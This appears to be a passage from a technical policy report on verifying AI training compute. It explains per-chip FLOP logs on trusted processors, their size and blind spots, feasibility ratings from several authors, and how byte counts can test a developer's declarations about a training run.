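A session's count can only rise, so the higher count is always the more recent one. An example with three chips shows why the log needs a separate entry for each source. Suppose chip A has performed 5 units of work, B 3 and C 4. The last column shows what would happen if each chip kept only one running total and added every total it received.

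| Event | Receiver's log afterwards | Sum of the log | Single running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sends data to B | A 5, B 3 | 8 | 8 |
| B sends data to C | A 5, B 3, C 4 | 12 | 12 |
| C sends data to A | A 5, B 3, C 4 | 12 | 17 |
| A performs 2 more units and sends data to B | A 7, B 3, C 4 | 14 | 27 |

The three chips have performed 14 units in all, and B's log correctly adds up to 14. The single running total is nearly twice as high, because A's first 5 units return to A through B and C and then go to B again. C's log still adds up to 12 at the end, which is correct because A's last two units have not influenced the data C holds.

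In a real training run, each gradient exchange gives every chip some influence on every other chip. If 16,384 chips train one model, the log that comes with the finished model has 16,384 entries, which add up to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the same chips train eight models separately in equal groups, each model's log has 2,048 entries, which add up to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The log therefore shows how many chips took part in the run, which ones they were and how many FLOP each performed.

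A byte counter measures how much data a chip sends, while the log uses the same traffic as evidence of which chips contributed. The log gains an entry when a new chip sends even one kilobyte, which barely changes the byte count. If a chip already in the log sends a terabyte, the byte count rises a lot, but the log only updates that chip's existing entry.

### The size of the log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the FLOP count, so a log with a million sources is roughly 30 megabytes. A full record of every operation would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips.

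They consider 30 megabytes insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. In a ring, whether the log is insignificant depends on the size of each message. With 16,384 chips, the example's 800-gigabyte gradient travels in pieces of 49 megabytes, and sending a 0.46-megabyte log ahead of each piece adds about 1% to the traffic. With a million chips, the pieces would shrink to 0.8 megabytes and the log would grow to 28 megabytes, 35 times the size of each piece. A cluster of that size would need a shorter log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts of whole groups of chips.

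### What the log counts and what it misses

The log records work that could have influenced a model, which may include more than the work of training it. If a chip spends a week on another job and then joins a run in the same session, that week's work is counted in the run's total. Restarting the chip before it joins the run prevents this. Two runs that share data also appear in each other's logs, even if the data made little difference.

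The log can also miss work that counts under the law. For example, a chip may generate training examples and never send some of them. Petrie and Aarne note that their count may leave out work on unsent data, whereas the European Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate discarded examples.

When a run continues from a saved model, the chips that trained the earlier version may no longer be in use. In this design, data leaving the cluster can therefore carry a signed certificate with its log, and the Interlocks can combine that log with the new one when training resumes. If each stage takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the combined log shows 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold even though neither stage exceeds it alone.

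A saved model without a certificate counts as outside data, like text or images. The Interlock would log a hash, a short code that identifies the data. An auditor would then have to confirm where the data came from, or the system would hold it back for some time. In Petrie and Aarne's example, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

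The log reveals less than a registry of training runs, because an entry contains only an ID and a number. But the log still shows how many chips took part, which a developer may want to keep secret. The trusted processor could add up the entries itself and report only whether the total was below a limit.

Developers would also have to trust that the device did nothing else. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency wanted to use to give government agencies access to telephone calls. Few companies adopted it, partly because of privacy concerns. Petrie and Aarne want their design to be open to outside auditors and propose requiring several parties to approve any change to its software.

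An inspector could also record traffic without adding a device to every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that uses network taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. The paper does not settle how inspectors would verify that the declared work complied with the rules, so they would have to combine the record with another method, such as repeating parts of a run.

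### How ready the designs are

Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible these designs are, and so does Ansari. Ansari's scale has four levels: "currently deployable" means that working systems exist; "near-term" means that only engineering work remains; "requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype; and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build the design. A dash marks a design without a separate rating.

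| Design | What it supplies | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud providers' records | Chips and hours per customer | – | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips | Maximum number of chips | – | Near-term |
| Registry of chip use | Declared membership | High, under 1 year | – |
| Repeating parts of a run | Parameters and global batch | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires R&D |
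| Pods with limited bandwidth | Maximum size of a run | High, under 1 year | Near-term for outside equipment, speculative on the chip |
| On-chip FLOP meters | FLOP of each chip | – | Requires R&D |
| Trusted processor with a log | FLOP and membership | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D |

The designs that inspectors could use soonest rely on declarations or physical access to data centres. Those that measure a run directly are the least mature. Ansari cites a study that rates on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if work started now, enough chips would not be in use until 2032 at the earliest.

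Petrie and Aarne give a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for trusted processors built into new chips. Adding them to existing chips could be faster, and Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years. Ansari quotes the designers' warning that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The two ratings of bandwidth limits differ less than they appear to, because Scher and Thiergart assume in theirs that there are also outside network equipment, regular visits and cameras. Ansari doubts that such limits will work for long, since new training methods need less and less communication. He also finds no quantitative analysis of which limits would stop the largest training runs without hindering legitimate work. Scher and Thiergart recommend one megabit per second but describe this figure as illustrative and not final.

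Cost is harder to judge without a prototype. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the device, and 20% if leaders strongly support it. Failures could cost more than the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a very low rate of false tampering alarms could interrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips.

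### What a byte counter can still check

An inspector can use a byte count to test several of a developer's declarations without new hardware, but would need a secure meter if they suspected deception. The inspector uses the declared parameters, steps and exchange method to calculate how many bytes one chip should have sent, then compares the result with the reading. For the example run on 16,384 chips, the reading is 800 petabytes. The next table shows what the inspector would find if one part of the declaration were wrong.

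| Declaration | Expected bytes | Comparison with the reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 billion parameters, 500,000 steps, plain all-reduce (correct) | 800 PB | Agrees |
| 200 billion parameters | 400 PB | Reading is twice as high |
| 250,000 steps | 400 PB | Reading is twice as high |
| Full sharding | 1,200 PB | Reading is a third lower |
| 2,048 chips | 799.6 PB | Agrees |

Even if readings can be off by 16%, as in Hanindhito and colleagues' one-server run, they clearly show errors in the declared model size, number of steps or sharding method, but not in the number of chips. If a reading doesn't match the declaration, the byte count alone can't show which part of the declaration is wrong, but time-stamped readings would separate the number of steps from the bytes per step.

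Together with a FLOP meter, the count also tests the declared number of tokens per replica, because the ratio of FLOP to bytes depends on that number. With a trustworthy list of the run's chips, the inspector could then calculate the total compute in two ways. The first is to add up the FLOP meter readings, which gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the example. The second is to multiply the checked tokens per replica by the number of replicas to get the global batch, B, and then calculate 6 × parameters × B × steps, which gives the same total. A large difference between the two results would point to recomputation, a wrong declaration or a faulty meter.

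Time-stamped byte counts could also partly test the list of chips. All chips in a run normally exchange gradients at the same point in each step, so their bursts of traffic should coincide for weeks, whereas those of separate runs would tend to drift out of sync. Petrie and Aarne write that a trusted device could probably check basic communication patterns without changes to the developer's software, but they warn that pattern-based checks can produce both false positives and false negatives. Comparing the bursts could expose a chip that doesn't belong on the list, but the inspector could find a chip missing from the list only with readings from that chip too.
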